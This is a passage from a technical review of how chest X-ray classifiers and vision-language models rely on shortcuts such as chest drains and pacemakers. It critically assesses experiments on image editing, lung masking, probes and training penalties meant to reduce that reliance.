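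Leftover pneumothorax could also cause false alarms. The second classifier, which provides a check on this, found no pneumothorax in most of the same images, which suggests that most of the edits worked. But the check depends on that classifier's sensitivity, which the paper does not report, because a classifier could also miss pneumothorax that the edit left behind. If a fifth of the real test images showed a pneumothorax, a classifier could miss a quarter of them and still be about 94% accurate.

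The two classifiers also differ in design, training data and task, so the comparison does not show what made the second one more robust. Learning to outline the pneumothorax may have helped, because a drain does not reveal exactly where the air is.

A parallel experiment suggests that the edits were good. The team erased signs of COVID-19 from 2,774 images and left everything else intact, including the letters that mark the side of the body. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 5.5% for a classifier trained on positive and negative cases from different sources, but barely changed, from 74.4% to 76.0%, for one trained on cases from a common source. Editing therefore does not always cause false alarms.

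The pneumothorax test shows that the first classifier often predicts pneumothorax even after the disease has been erased from the image. The drain is the most likely reason, but the edit also preserves the patient's position and any ECG leads. The paper does not report the classifier's accuracy on the 16 real images that show a drain without a pneumothorax. That would have been a useful comparison, because even 16 images could distinguish an accuracy near 18% from one near 90%.

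The team also used RadEdit to add pacemakers to 744 images of healthy patients to test networks that outline the lungs. A network trained on 911 images of mostly healthy patients traced around the pacemaker as if it were the edge of the lung, and its Dice score fell from 97.4% to 85.0%. The score of a network trained on a more varied set of 169,206 images fell from 95.5% to 87.3%. The edits may have caused some of the loss by moving the lung borders. Even so, a device can evidently distort an automatic lung outline, which could affect any test that uses such outlines to hide the lungs.

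Microsoft's *Stress-testing biomedical vision models with RadEdit* links to the code and the trained diffusion model, which the company has released for research only.

### Classifying radiographs with the lungs covered

A simpler way to remove the disease is to black out the part of the image where it should be. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, did this with 93,203 frontal images from PadChest, using lung outlines that a program had drawn. They trained a separate set of networks on each of five versions of the images:

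- the full image
- the image with the lungs blacked out along their outline
- the image with a box around both lungs blacked out, which also hides most of the heart
- only the lungs
- only the box

Networks did well when the training and test images were covered in the same way. For effusion, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.93. Even networks trained and tested without the image content inside the box had an AUROC of at least 0.74 for every finding, with the lowest for pneumonia.

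The team also tested the networks trained on full images on images with parts hidden. The networks recognized all five findings better with the lungs covered than with only the lungs visible. In the 2024 preprint, Sourget and colleagues report AUROCs for effusion of 0.86 with the lungs covered, 0.47 with only the lungs visible, and 0.91 with only the box visible. When the team gradually enlarged the cover over the lungs, performance for most findings fell sharply only after most of the image was black.

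The next table gives AUROCs for each finding. The first column of figures is for a simple formula that predicts the finding in PadChest from the patient's birth year and sex and the beam direction. The other columns are for the networks, tested on uncovered images from ChestX-ray14.

| Finding | Age, sex and view only | Trained on full images | Lungs covered | Box covered | Only lungs | Only box |
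|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Effusion | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Pneumonia | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The team expected networks trained on images without lungs to do badly on another dataset, because shortcuts often fail to transfer. They did, but the new images came from a different source and also showed lungs, which these networks had never seen. Networks trained only on lungs did almost as badly, although they had learned from the right part of the image. Covering the lungs in ChestX-ray14 as well would have separated the effect of the new source from the effect of the unfamiliar lungs.

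### What the network could be using

An AUROC well above 0.5 with the lungs erased means something else in the image predicts the finding. Devices are one of several candidates, since an endotracheal tube in the neck or a pacemaker case near the shoulder may remain visible.

Some signs of disease lie outside the lung outline. An enlarged heart stays visible when only the lungs are blacked out, and pleural fluid collects around the lungs, where the outline may not include it. The blacked-out shape can also reveal the disease, because a collapsed lung has a smaller outline. In a parallel experiment on eye photographs, the team found that changing the mask size for only one of the two diagnoses strongly affected AUROC. A box-shaped mask hides the lungs' exact shape but still shows their height and width.

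The rest of the image also contains clues to age, sex and beam direction. The networks did better than the formula based on these three, so they used other information too, but that information could include body size, arm position or the hospital's equipment.

Covering the lungs also hides some devices. Much of a chest drain lies over the lung, so the test removes part of the best-known shortcut for pneumothorax along with the disease. PadChest labels tubes, so comparing AUROC between covered images with and without them would have tested the role of devices more directly.

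Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read 75 images, three for each combination of finding and covering. The images without lungs contained 35 instances of the five findings, and the resident identified two. One was an enlarged heart that the lung-shaped mask had left visible. The team takes this as evidence that the networks use features irrelevant to an expert.

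The comparison favors the networks, though. They had trained on thousands of blacked-out images, and AUROC measures how well they rank patients, which they can do better than chance even when the evidence is weak, whereas the resident had to name a diagnosis. If asked instead which of two patients was more likely to have an effusion, the resident might have chosen the one with more tubes and been right more than half the time.

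The team also used SHAP, a method that hides different combinations of image regions and calculates how much each region contributes to the score. Suppose a classifier's cardiomegaly score is 0.8 for the full image, 0.5 with the pacemaker hidden, 0.4 with the heart hidden, and 0.2 with both hidden. The pacemaker adds 0.3 when the heart is visible and 0.2 when it is hidden, so its contribution is the average, 0.25. The heart's contribution is 0.35.

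In one example, SHAP showed that a pacemaker raised the cardiomegaly score, though the heart itself also contributed. This is the study's most direct evidence about devices, but it comes from individual images, with no count of how often the pattern occurred. When the lungs were covered, SHAP highlighted areas at the edge of the image for no apparent reason. The published paper says that the masking method shows only a risk of shortcut learning, which further analysis would have to confirm.

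### Covering, inpainting and editing

Covered images look unlike anything in the training data of a network trained on full images. When Sourget and colleagues plotted the features that such a network calculated, the images clustered by type of covering. The features of lung-only images were the least similar to those of full images. This may explain the AUROC of 0.47 for effusion. Networks trained on lungs alone detected effusion well, so the lungs contain the evidence, but a network trained on full images may be unable to use it when everything around the lungs is black.

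| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Covering, with retraining | Whether the rest of the image predicts the finding | Does not show what an ordinary classifier uses |
| Covering, without retraining | Whether an ordinary classifier can score well without the region | The image is unfamiliar, and the cover's shape may be a clue |
| Inpainting | How the score changes when plausible tissue replaces the region | Nobody knows what was really behind it, and traces may remain |
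| Full editing | How the score changes when one feature changes and the rest stays | The edit may fail or alter other features |

Covering a region with black pixels ensures that no disease remains visible there. Inpainting produces an image more like the classifier's training data, but traces may remain, as the faint devices left by *PCXR-Copilot* show. Editing can also adjust the surrounding tissue, but the evaluator has to trust a model trained on the same kind of biased archives as the classifier.

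Some developers mask everything outside the lungs to prevent shortcuts, but the results are equally hard to interpret. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) found that a tight mask consistently lowered performance and a looser one lowered it less. The paper suggests that tight masks remove useful diagnostic context, but performance would also drop if the masks removed devices that predicted the disease.

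For drains, the clearest test would use four versions of each image: the original, one without the pneumothorax, one without the drain, and one without either. RadEdit produces the version without the pneumothorax, and FastDiME produces the version without the drain. If a classifier gave higher scores to images with only the drain than to images with neither, and the edits had changed nothing else, the drain would be the cause.

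## Chest drains in models trained on images and reports

The classifiers in the earlier experiments learned from short lists of labels. Many newer models learn from the radiologist's report, which often mentions the drain as well as the pneumothorax. In principle, this could teach a model to distinguish the two. Most of the models tested so far still did better on images with drains, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

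### How a model learns from reports

The usual method, contrastive training, uses two networks. An image encoder turns each radiograph into a list of numbers, *v*, and a text encoder turns each report into a list of the same length, *u*. The training program takes a batch of radiographs and reports and calculates the similarity of every image to every report, from −1 to 1. The penalty for image *i* is

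−log [ exp(sim(*v*_i, *u*_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(*v*_i, *u*_j)/τ) ]

The sum covers all the reports in the batch, and τ is a small number that magnifies differences in similarity. The penalty is low when an image is much closer to its own report than to the others.

The trained model can then score a finding without any labeled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. An evaluator compares the image with two phrases, one naming the disease and one describing a normal image, and converts the two similarities into a probability.

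Training a model to match reports with images encourages it to distinguish chest drains from pneumothorax, because some reports describe a drain but no pneumothorax. But the training loss scores each report as a whole, so the model does not have to link each phrase to the right part of the image. If most reports that mention a pneumothorax also mention a chest drain, the model can learn to associate the word "pneumothorax" with images of drains.

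In *RadPRISM*, Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the findings by splitting each report into 19 topics, including chest drains and pneumothorax, and giving each topic its own set of image features. The average AUROC rose from 0.717 with whole reports to 0.868. However, the text about pneumothorax is still paired with images that often show a drain, and training does not penalize the pneumothorax features for responding to the drain.

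On radiographs from Stanford, the model detected pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.973. The brightest point of its attention map, which marks the areas the model weighted most, fell inside the radiologist's outline of the pneumothorax in only 10% of cases (95% confidence interval 0 to 30%), compared with 98% for cardiomegaly. Drexel and colleagues think the model relied on context, such as chest drains and differences between the two lungs, because the edge of a collapsed lung is barely visible at the resolution they used. They did not compare images with and without drains. Drains often cross the pneumothorax, so if the model had focused on them, the brightest point should have fallen inside the outline more often.

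### Six models tested without further training

Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, directly tested whether six models of this kind depend on drains. CLIP is an earlier model that learned from everyday pictures and their captions. Using the 25,596 test images of ChestX-ray14, they compared a group in which every pneumothorax patient had a drain with one in which none did. The drain labels came from NEATX for the pneumothorax images and from a detector trained on the NEATX labels for the rest.

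The paper shows each model's AUROC by group only as a bar chart. It reports the gap in numbers for another measure, the adjusted AUPRC. The AUPRC averages, over all thresholds, the share of flagged patients who really have the disease. The adjusted version is

1 − log(AUPRC) / log(π)

where π is the share of images with the disease. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. Five of the six models scored between 0.09 and 0.30 higher with drains than without. If 10% of patients have the disease, a rise from 0.30 to 0.60 means that the AUPRC doubles from 0.20 to 0.40.

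The table adds each model's overall AUROC for pneumothorax on MIMIC-CXR, which the team measured separately.

| Model | AUROC for pneumothorax, MIMIC-CXR | Higher adjusted AUPRC with drains | Scores clustered around 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.88 | Yes | Yes |
| MedImageInsight | 0.88 | Yes | No |
| CheXzero | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |
| BioViL | 0.72 | Yes | No |
| BioViL-T | 0.66 | Yes | No |
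| CXR-CLIP | 0.45 | No | Yes |

According to the abstract, all six models did worse without drains, but the results exclude CXR-CLIP from this finding. CXR-CLIP ranked pneumothorax patients slightly worse than chance, so the exception is not good evidence that it is robust.

As in the older experiments, pneumothoraces with drains may have been easier to see. BioViL-T's results offer some support for this, because it also did better on images with drains but seems to detect chest tubes poorly. *Med-AR* (2026), which compares models on many findings, lists an AUROC for detecting chest tubes of only 0.72 for BioViL-T, compared with 0.96 for MedCLIP. A model that barely recognizes tubes should gain little from them. The two papers used the models differently, so this evidence is only suggestive.

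The choice of phrases may also have contributed. The team compared each image with "Chest Pneumothorax" and "Chest No Findings". Patients with drains rarely have no findings, so a drain could raise the pneumothorax score by making the image look abnormal, even if the model had not linked drains to pneumothorax specifically. Using "no pneumothorax" as the second phrase would have tested that link better.

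### Scores near 0.5 and hidden features

A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often the disease occurs, so that 80% of patients with a score of 0.8 have it. Sourget and colleagues found that all six models were poorly calibrated and overconfident, though MedImageInsight was less so than the others. Three models gave nearly every image a score around 0.5, although only about 10% of the test images showed a pneumothorax. Two of these, MedCLIP and CheXzero, still ranked patients well.

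The scores may cluster near 0.5 because of how they were calculated. If an image has a similarity of 0.3 to one phrase and 0.2 to the other, converting these directly into a probability gives 1/(1 + e^−0.1), or 0.52. Dividing both by a τ of 0.05 first, as in training, gives 0.88. The ranking is the same either way, so scores near 0.5 are little evidence of whether a model relies on drains. The team also plotted calibration for all images together, which cannot show whether healthy patients with drains received higher scores.

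The team analysed the models' features for sex, race and age, but not for drains. When they reduced the features to two dimensions and plotted them, men and women did not form separate clusters. Yet a small neural network could identify a patient's sex from MedCLIP's features with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.59 for a linear classifier. A plot without visible clusters is therefore poor evidence that the features lack information about sex, or presumably about drains. The team also notes that information can be present in the features without affecting the diagnosis.

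### Seventeen probes inside MedCLIP

Pedersen and colleagues expected a model that relies on shortcuts to be overconfident, so MedCLIP's scores near 0.5 puzzled them. In August 2026 they reported an experiment on its image encoder, a network with 16 blocks that process the image in sequence. MedCLIP was trained on CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and two smaller collections. Its training pairs an image with any text that mentions similar medical concepts, even if the text comes from a different patient.

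A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's intermediate output. Pedersen and colleagues attached one to each block and one to the encoder's final output. Each probe averages the output over the whole image and turns the result into a score in the same way as the last layer in the Michigan experiment. The team froze the encoder and trained only the probes, using 69,625 ChestX-ray14 images, of which 3.1% showed a pneumothorax. A probe that does well shows that the output it reads contains information that predicts the disease, but not which feature of the image that information came from.

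The last probe had an AUROC of 0.839 overall, 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for those without. It was overconfident, but slightly less so for images with drains. That difference could arise even if the probe ignored drains. By the team's counts, 14% of the test images labeled as having a drain showed a pneumothorax, compared with 7% of the others, so scores that were too high in both groups would be closer to the actual rate in the drain group.

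The team measured confidence at each block as the distance of the score from 0.5. Confidence was low and stable in all four groups until block 13. It then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with pneumothorax, with or without a drain. It stayed below 0.25 for patients without pneumothorax, but was higher for those with a drain than for those without one. The team considers this consistent with a drain shortcut because of an earlier experiment with planted marks, which introduced the layer-wise method. In that experiment, small local marks raised confidence in late layers, and noise across the whole image raised it in early ones.

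The pattern is weak evidence for that conclusion. From block 13 on, the main division is between patients with and without pneumothorax, as it would be in a classifier that had learned to recognize the disease. The edge of a collapsed lung is also small and local, so it too should matter mostly in late layers. The confidence measure also ignores whether a score is above or below 0.5. If healthy patients scored 0.4 without a drain and 0.6 with one, both groups would have a confidence of 0.1, and the measure would miss a large increase associated with the drain. The average score of each group at each block would have shown it.

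Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, propose a different warning sign. They argue that a shortcut does harm only if it is easier to learn than the real signs, and that easy features appear in a network's early layers. In one test, they trained networks to classify pictures of clothing, each with a second picture above it that also gave away the answer. When the second picture was a handwritten digit, blanking it out cut accuracy to 51%. When it was a harder photograph of a car or an airplane, accuracy stayed at 99% after blanking, so the network had learned to recognize the clothing.

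By this standard, if MedCLIP had a harmful drain shortcut, confidence should have risen at an earlier block for pneumothorax patients with drains than for those without. It rose from block 13 in both groups. But Murali and colleagues studied networks during training, and their rule may not apply to probes on a frozen network.

### Drains that the labels missed

For patients without pneumothorax, Pedersen and colleagues reused the detector's drain labels from the 2025 test. The detector had labeled 12,437 images in this group "no drain". They looked at five of these and found a small drain in three. They present these as standout cases, so they can't be used to estimate the detector's error rate.

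The detector probably also flagged drains that weren't there. It flagged a drain in 10,494 of the 22,931 test images without pneumothorax, or 46%. Moreira and colleagues found drains on only 14.3% of their intensive care images, even though they had picked the images with the most devices.

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* shows one way to reduce such errors. From CheXpert, the team kept only images with drain scores in roughly the top or bottom tenth. This leaves mainly obvious cases, so the results may not apply to faint or partly hidden drains.

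Mislabeling drains in healthy patients can create a gap in AUROC, whereas the errors described earlier, which involved diseased patients, usually made a gap look smaller. In the invented four-group model, the AUROC was 1 both with and without a device. Suppose that 20 of every 100 healthy patients labeled "no drain" really have one. They score 0.6, above the 0.5 of diseased patients without drains, so the AUROC in the group labeled "no drain" falls to 0.8. The AUROC in the drain group stays at 1, so the labeling errors create a gap of 0.2.

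The three overlooked drains therefore do not explain the small MedCLIP gap. Such errors would have widened the gap if the classifier scores images with drains higher, and would have made little difference if it does not or if the drains are too faint for it to detect.

### Why the gap is only 0.028

The gap in the 2019 audit was 0.17, about six times as large. Chance does not fully explain the smaller gap, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.05 under a standard approximation that does not account for repeated images of the same patients.

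Little evidence suggests that MedCLIP is simply a better model. Its overall AUROC of 0.839 is below the audited classifier's 0.87, and it was one of the five models that did better with drains in the 2025 test on the same images. The *Med-AR* figure of 0.96 for chest tubes also suggests that MedCLIP's features contain plenty of information about drains.

The comparison group is a more likely explanation. If Pedersen and colleagues had compared both groups of pneumothorax patients with the same healthy patients, the overall AUROC would be the weighted average of the two groups' AUROCs, 0.830. They reported 0.839, so they evidently compared each group with healthy patients who had the same drain label. If the classifier raises the score of every image with a drain by the same amount, that increase largely cancels out in this comparison. The classifier could therefore depend on drains much more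 than the gap of 0.028 suggests.

The overall AUROC of 0.839 is slight evidence of such a bonus. In about half of all pairs of a diseased and a healthy patient, only one patient has a drain label. The classifier must have ranked about 85% of these mixed pairs correctly to reach that AUROC, compared with 83% if drains made no difference to the scores of healthy patients. The diseased patient has the drain in two thirds of the mixed pairs, so a bonus would help more often than it hurt. Reporting results separately for mixed pairs where the diseased patient has the drain and those where the healthy patient does would show the size of the bonus.

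The probe may have reduced the dependence as well. It learned to separate pneumothorax from everything else in the archive, including other diseases, so general signs of illness helped it less than they would help a model choosing between "pneumothorax" and "no findings". But its training images contained the usual association between drains and pneumothorax, so it could still have given a drain feature a large weight. Testing MedCLIP both ways on the same four groups, with drain labels checked by a person, would distinguish between these explanations.

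### Devices other than drains

No study from 2026 appears to have measured whether a large radiology model's diagnoses depend on pacemakers, ECG leads or breathing tubes. The closest is a supplementary experiment in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which used OpenFlamingo-4B, a general-purpose model that generates text from images and text.

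Researchers asked a model whether each of 400 CheXpert images was normal or abnormal. They used a separate program to rate how well about 10,000 English words fitted each image, and looked for the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to each word. They then calculated how a small shift in that direction would change the probability of the answer "abnormal". One of the top words was "wiring", and the images that matched it best showed pacemaker and ECG leads.

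In tests with simple shapes, this method correctly identified the direction of a misleading feature's effect 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method based on correlations alone. Janizek and colleagues confirmed several of their findings on skin photographs by editing the images, but did not do this for the radiographs. "Abnormal" is also a broad category, and a pacemaker does show that a patient has had heart trouble, so the result is weak evidence of whether the model would mistake a pacemaker for an enlarged heart.

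Ranjit and colleagues point out that models that write answers usually give no probability that a user could compare with a threshold, so an evaluator would have to compare the four groups by sensitivity and false positive rate instead of AUROC.

Some models trained on images and reports barely use the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight systems yes-or-no questions about findings, then repeated the questions with another patient's radiograph. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes whatever the image showed. Among the four systems that did use the image, 48% to 60% of correct answers changed when the new radiograph had the opposite label. A model that always answers yes would seem not to depend on devices, because erasing a pacemaker could never change its answer. To isolate the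 effect of a device, the same questions could be asked about an original image and a copy with only the pacemaker removed, since swapping whole radiographs also changes the disease and the patient.

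## Penalizing device features during training

A frozen encoder can keep information about devices, as in the Michigan experiment, and a last layer fitted to biased data can then use it. A developer can discourage this by adding a term to the training loss that grows with the device's influence on the score. Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, tested such penalties on chest drains in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026).

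### A training set in which the drain gives the answer

The team selected 1,152 CheXpert images, one per patient. Half showed both a pneumothorax and a drain, and half showed neither, with the drains labeled by a detector. The drain therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Group DRO would not help here, because two of the four groups are empty.

RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest radiographs without diagnostic labels, converted each image patch into 768 numbers. The team averaged these across patches to get one list, *z*, for the whole image. They kept the encoder frozen and trained only a linear readout with weights **w**, like the last layer in the Michigan experiment.

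To find out how a drain changes *z*, the team used 600 other images, 150 from each of the four groups. They subtracted the average for images without a drain from the average for images with one, and scaled the result to length 1:

δ = mean(*z* with drain) − mean(*z* without drain), **v** = δ / ‖δ‖

Half of the images on each side of the subtraction show a pneumothorax, so the effect of the disease cancels out. It would not cancel in the 1,152 training images, because every patient with a drain also has a pneumothorax. A direction calculated from those images would combine the effects of the drain and the disease, so penalizing it would suppress both.

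The training loss is then the usual average loss plus a penalty:

L = average loss + λ · (**w** · **v**)²

Moving an image's features a distance *a* along **v** changes the score by *a*(**w** · **v**), so the score stays the same if **w** · **v** is zero. λ sets how strongly training penalizes a nonzero **w** · **v**. Fel and colleagues tried several versions of the penalty and proved that, with a linear readout and fixed features, all of them are multiples of (**w** · **v**)².

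Suppose an image has only two features. The first is 1 with a pneumothorax and −1 without. The second is 3 with a drain and −3 without, because metal is conspicuous. In the training images the features are always (1, 3) or (−1, −3), so any weights for which *w*₁ + 3*w*₂ = 4 give the same scores, 4 and −4. Standard training that starts from zero changes the weights in the ratio 1 to 3 and reaches (0.4, 1.2). The drain direction is (0, 1), so the penalty is λ*w*₂², and the weights (4, 0) make it zero without losing accuracy on the training images.

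| Group | Features | Score with weights (0.4, 1.2) | Score with weights (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased with drain | (1, 3) | 4 | 4 |
| Diseased without drain | (1, −3) | −3.2 | 4 |
| Healthy with drain | (−1, 3) | 3.2 | −4 |
| Healthy without drain | (−1, −3) | −4 | −4 |

If a positive score means pneumothorax, the standard weights misclassify both groups missing from the training data. With real features, a pneumothorax may also move the features partly along **v**, in which case the readout loses that part of the evidence.

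### Letting a language model pick out the shortcuts

The team also built the penalty without giving the program labels for which images showed drains. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a list of numbers as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Their dictionary had 12,288 features, and each image patch could use only 64 of them. Individual features in these dictionaries often match something a person can recognize. The procedure had four steps.

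1. Keep the 120 features that best separated the training images with pneumothorax from those without.
2. For each feature, show a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the five radiographs that activated the feature most, with the active areas marked. The model described the feature and scored it from 0 to 10.
3. Keep the features that scored at least 8, and use their activity to rank the 600 balanced images separately within each diagnosis. The top 40% stand in for images with a drain and the bottom 40% for images without one.
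4. Pair the images from the two ends and calculate the average difference. Add the main ways in which the pairs vary, up to a total of eight directions, and penalize the readout's weights along all of them.

One prompt was about tubes, drains and lines, and included the fact that every pneumothorax patient in the training data had a drain. It yielded 24 features. The other prompt was broader, covering anything that might correlate with pneumothorax but was not evidence of it, and yielded 38 features, including 18 of the first 24. It listed medical devices as an example but did not refer to drains. Its features covered chest drains, ECG leads, printed text and the black borders of images.

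The eight directions contained almost all of the drain direction calculated from labels, with projection lengths of 0.982 and 0.983 out of 1, so the language model had found the drain. But the team still needed drain labels to assemble the 600 balanced images and to choose the settings on a validation set. Ranking the original 1,152 images would not have worked, because within each diagnosis either all the images show a drain or none do.

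### Accuracy in groups of 25 patients

The test set had 100 patients, 25 in each of the four groups. Worst-group accuracy, the readout's accuracy in the group where it does worst, was 33.3% with standard training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Penalties based on the drain labels closed most of that gap, and some penalties based on the language model's choices matched or exceeded 56.0%.

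In a group of 25, each patient accounts for 4 percentage points of accuracy. An accuracy of 56% means 14 correct answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 37% to 73%. The team tested all the readouts on the same patients, so comparisons between them are somewhat more precise than that interval suggests. Still, a lead of a few points over balanced training could come from one or two patients. The team averaged each result over three training runs, but this does not reduce the uncertainty from having so few patients.

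Taking the worst of four small groups also lowers the figure. If a readout were right for 70% of patients in every group, its worst-group accuracy in a test of this size would be about 61% on average, because of chance variation between groups. Even so, 56% after balanced training is poor for a yes-or-no question. The features may be part of the reason, since averaging over the whole image dilutes the signal from a thin line at the edge of one lung.

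Methods that delete the drain direction from the features before training the readout also came close to the results of balanced training. This is expected, because with a frozen encoder and a linear readout, a very strong penalty has nearly the same effect as deletion. The experiment is good evidence that a drain shortcut can be reduced even when the training images contain no counterexamples, but it is weak evidence for preferring one method over another.

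### Weighting the images and matching the features

Most archives do contain counterexamples, which makes it possible to give them more weight. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, combined such weights with a penalty. Their auxiliary label records the suspected shortcut for every training image, and the finished classifier does not need it. An image with diagnosis *y* and shortcut label *v* gets the weight

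*u* = P(*y*) P(*v*) / P(*y*, *v*)

Each patient's weight is the frequency their combination of diagnosis and shortcut would have if the two were unrelated, divided by its actual frequency. In the first section's example, where 90% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy patients have devices, a diseased patient with a device gets a weight of 0.56 and one without gets 5. In the weighted data, the device no longer predicts the disease.

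The penalty compares the network's features for images with and without the shortcut, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It is zero when the two sets of features have the same distribution. Training minimizes

Σ *u*ᵢ · lossᵢ + α · MMD²

For a linear model, Makar and colleagues prove that a small maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) limits the component of the weight vector along the difference between the two groups' average features. Fel and colleagues penalize much the same quantity. In a deep network, however, the MMD penalty acts on the features and pushes the encoder to drop information about the shortcut, whereas a penalty on a readout only has to keep the score from depending on that information.

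The penalty needs the weights because disease is more common among patients with a device. Without the weights, the features of patients with and without a device should therefore differ, and forcing them to match would remove signs of the disease.

Makar and colleagues adapted the Michigan experiment to test the method on CheXpert, with pneumonia as the diagnosis and sex as the shortcut. In the training data, 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men had no finding. The table gives the average AUROC over five repetitions.

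| Training | Test data with the same association | Test data with no association |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The standard network is a poor baseline because it did not learn even the shortcut well and its results varied widely between repetitions. Given the proportions in the training data, a program that recognized only the patient's sex would have an AUROC of about 0.86 on test data with the same association, but the network scored 0.71. The more useful comparison is with the network trained using weights alone. Adding the penalty raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.75 on test data without the association.

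These results may not carry over to devices. The method assumes that the shortcut and the diagnosis do not cause each other, but doctors insert drains because of a pneumothorax. It also requires images of every combination of shortcut and diagnosis. Two of the four combinations are missing from the 1,152 images in the drain experiment, and weighting cannot correct for missing combinations.

A newer comparison with real devices suggests that most of the benefit comes from the weights. In *SpurCon*, Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish pneumothorax from "No Finding" on CheXpert, with any support device as the shortcut. Within each diagnosis, about 98% of the training images had the same device status. An expert labeled a few images "device" or "no device". The team then averaged the features of each group and gave every other image the label of the nearer average.

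They then trained a small network on top of a frozen encoder to pull the features of similar images together. The pull was strongest for two images of the same patient with the same diagnosis, one with a device and one without. Such a pair is close to a natural version of the edited images in earlier sections, although the patient's condition may have changed between the two images.

| Training | Worst-group accuracy | AUROC |
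|---|---|---|
| Standard last layer | 35.6% | 0.690 |
| Last layer with weighted images | 71.0% | 0.888 |
| SpurCon, also with weighted images | 73.0% | 0.889 |

Weighting the images by their estimated group accounted for 35.4 of the 37.4 points gained. Three older methods reached between 51% and 59%, but the team ran them with different encoders, so those figures are weak evidence of how well the methods themselves work.

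### Copying a teacher that never saw the shortcut

Distillation requires clean data for only a small part of the archive. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* trains one network, the teacher, on a small set of images without the shortcut. A second network, the student, learns from the large biased set but is also trained to imitate the teacher.

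The imitation takes place at many depths, through probes like those in the MedCLIP experiment, attached to the layers of both networks. The student's loss is

L = usual loss + Σ D_KL(*p*ᵢ ‖ *q*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of disease that the student's probe gives at layer *i*, *q*ᵢ is the teacher's, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree. If the student is 95% sure of a pneumothorax at some layer because of a device, and the teacher is 60% sure, that layer adds about 0.33 to the loss.

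The experiment used 2,914 CheXpert images, half with pneumothorax, and set aside a fifth for the teacher. The artificial shortcuts were noise across the image, a small square in a fixed place, or a square in a random place. In the student's images, the shortcut matched the diagnosis perfectly. The table shows the difference in sensitivity between patients who fit that association and patients who contradict it, so 0 is ideal and 1 is the worst.

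| Mark | Standard training | Imitating only the final output | Imitating intermediate layers too | Trained without marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Fixed square | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Moving square | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Imitating the intermediate layers mattered, and five layers worked about as well as all seventeen. When the mark was a fixed square, the AUROC on test images where the mark was uninformative rose from 0.53 to 0.75, about the same as for a network trained without marks.

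Some of the teacher's images can contain the shortcut, but how many depends on the type of shortcut. When 15% of the teacher's pneumothorax images contained the moving square, the student was hardly affected. With the fixed square or the noise, performance began to drop at 5%. A teacher trained on images from another hospital also worked, but it needed more images.

A square is a crude stand-in for a drain. The teacher's clean images had no added marks, but they still came from CheXpert, where drains are common in patients with pneumothorax. The comparison was again with patients who had no finding. The teacher may therefore have learned to use drains and passed this on to the student, which the test would not reveal because it measures only dependence on squares. To apply the method to drains, a developer would have to choose the teacher's images by drain status. The paper recommends removing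 treatment devices from that set first.

### Showing the network where the disease is

An outline shows which pixels contain the disease, which an ordinary label does not, so training can penalize the network for marking the drain wherever it lies outside the outline. *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity* (Saab, Hooper and colleagues, 2022) develops a mathematical model of how this location information affects a network's use of shortcuts.

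The most detailed test with real drains is *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021), from a hospital in Munich. The team worked with the manufacturer Siemens Healthineers, which supplied the prototypes. In these, one part of the network draws the edge of the collapsed lung and another estimates the probability of pneumothorax. The test set contained 677 images with a pneumothorax on one side and 2,302 without any, all taken with the patient lying flat. A drain was visible in 75% of the images with a pneumothorax and 13% of those without.

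| Prototype | Training images | Pneumothorax images with an outline | AUROC with drain | AUROC without drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 112,120 | 47% | 0.767 | 0.601 |
| Algorithm 2 | 75,067 | 100% | 0.892 | 0.831 |

The gap shrank from 0.166 to 0.061. Each prototype's overall AUROC (0.726 and 0.877) equals the weighted average of its AUROCs for the two groups of pneumothorax patients, so both groups were evidently compared with the same controls. The comparison therefore avoids the uncertainty in the NIH audit.

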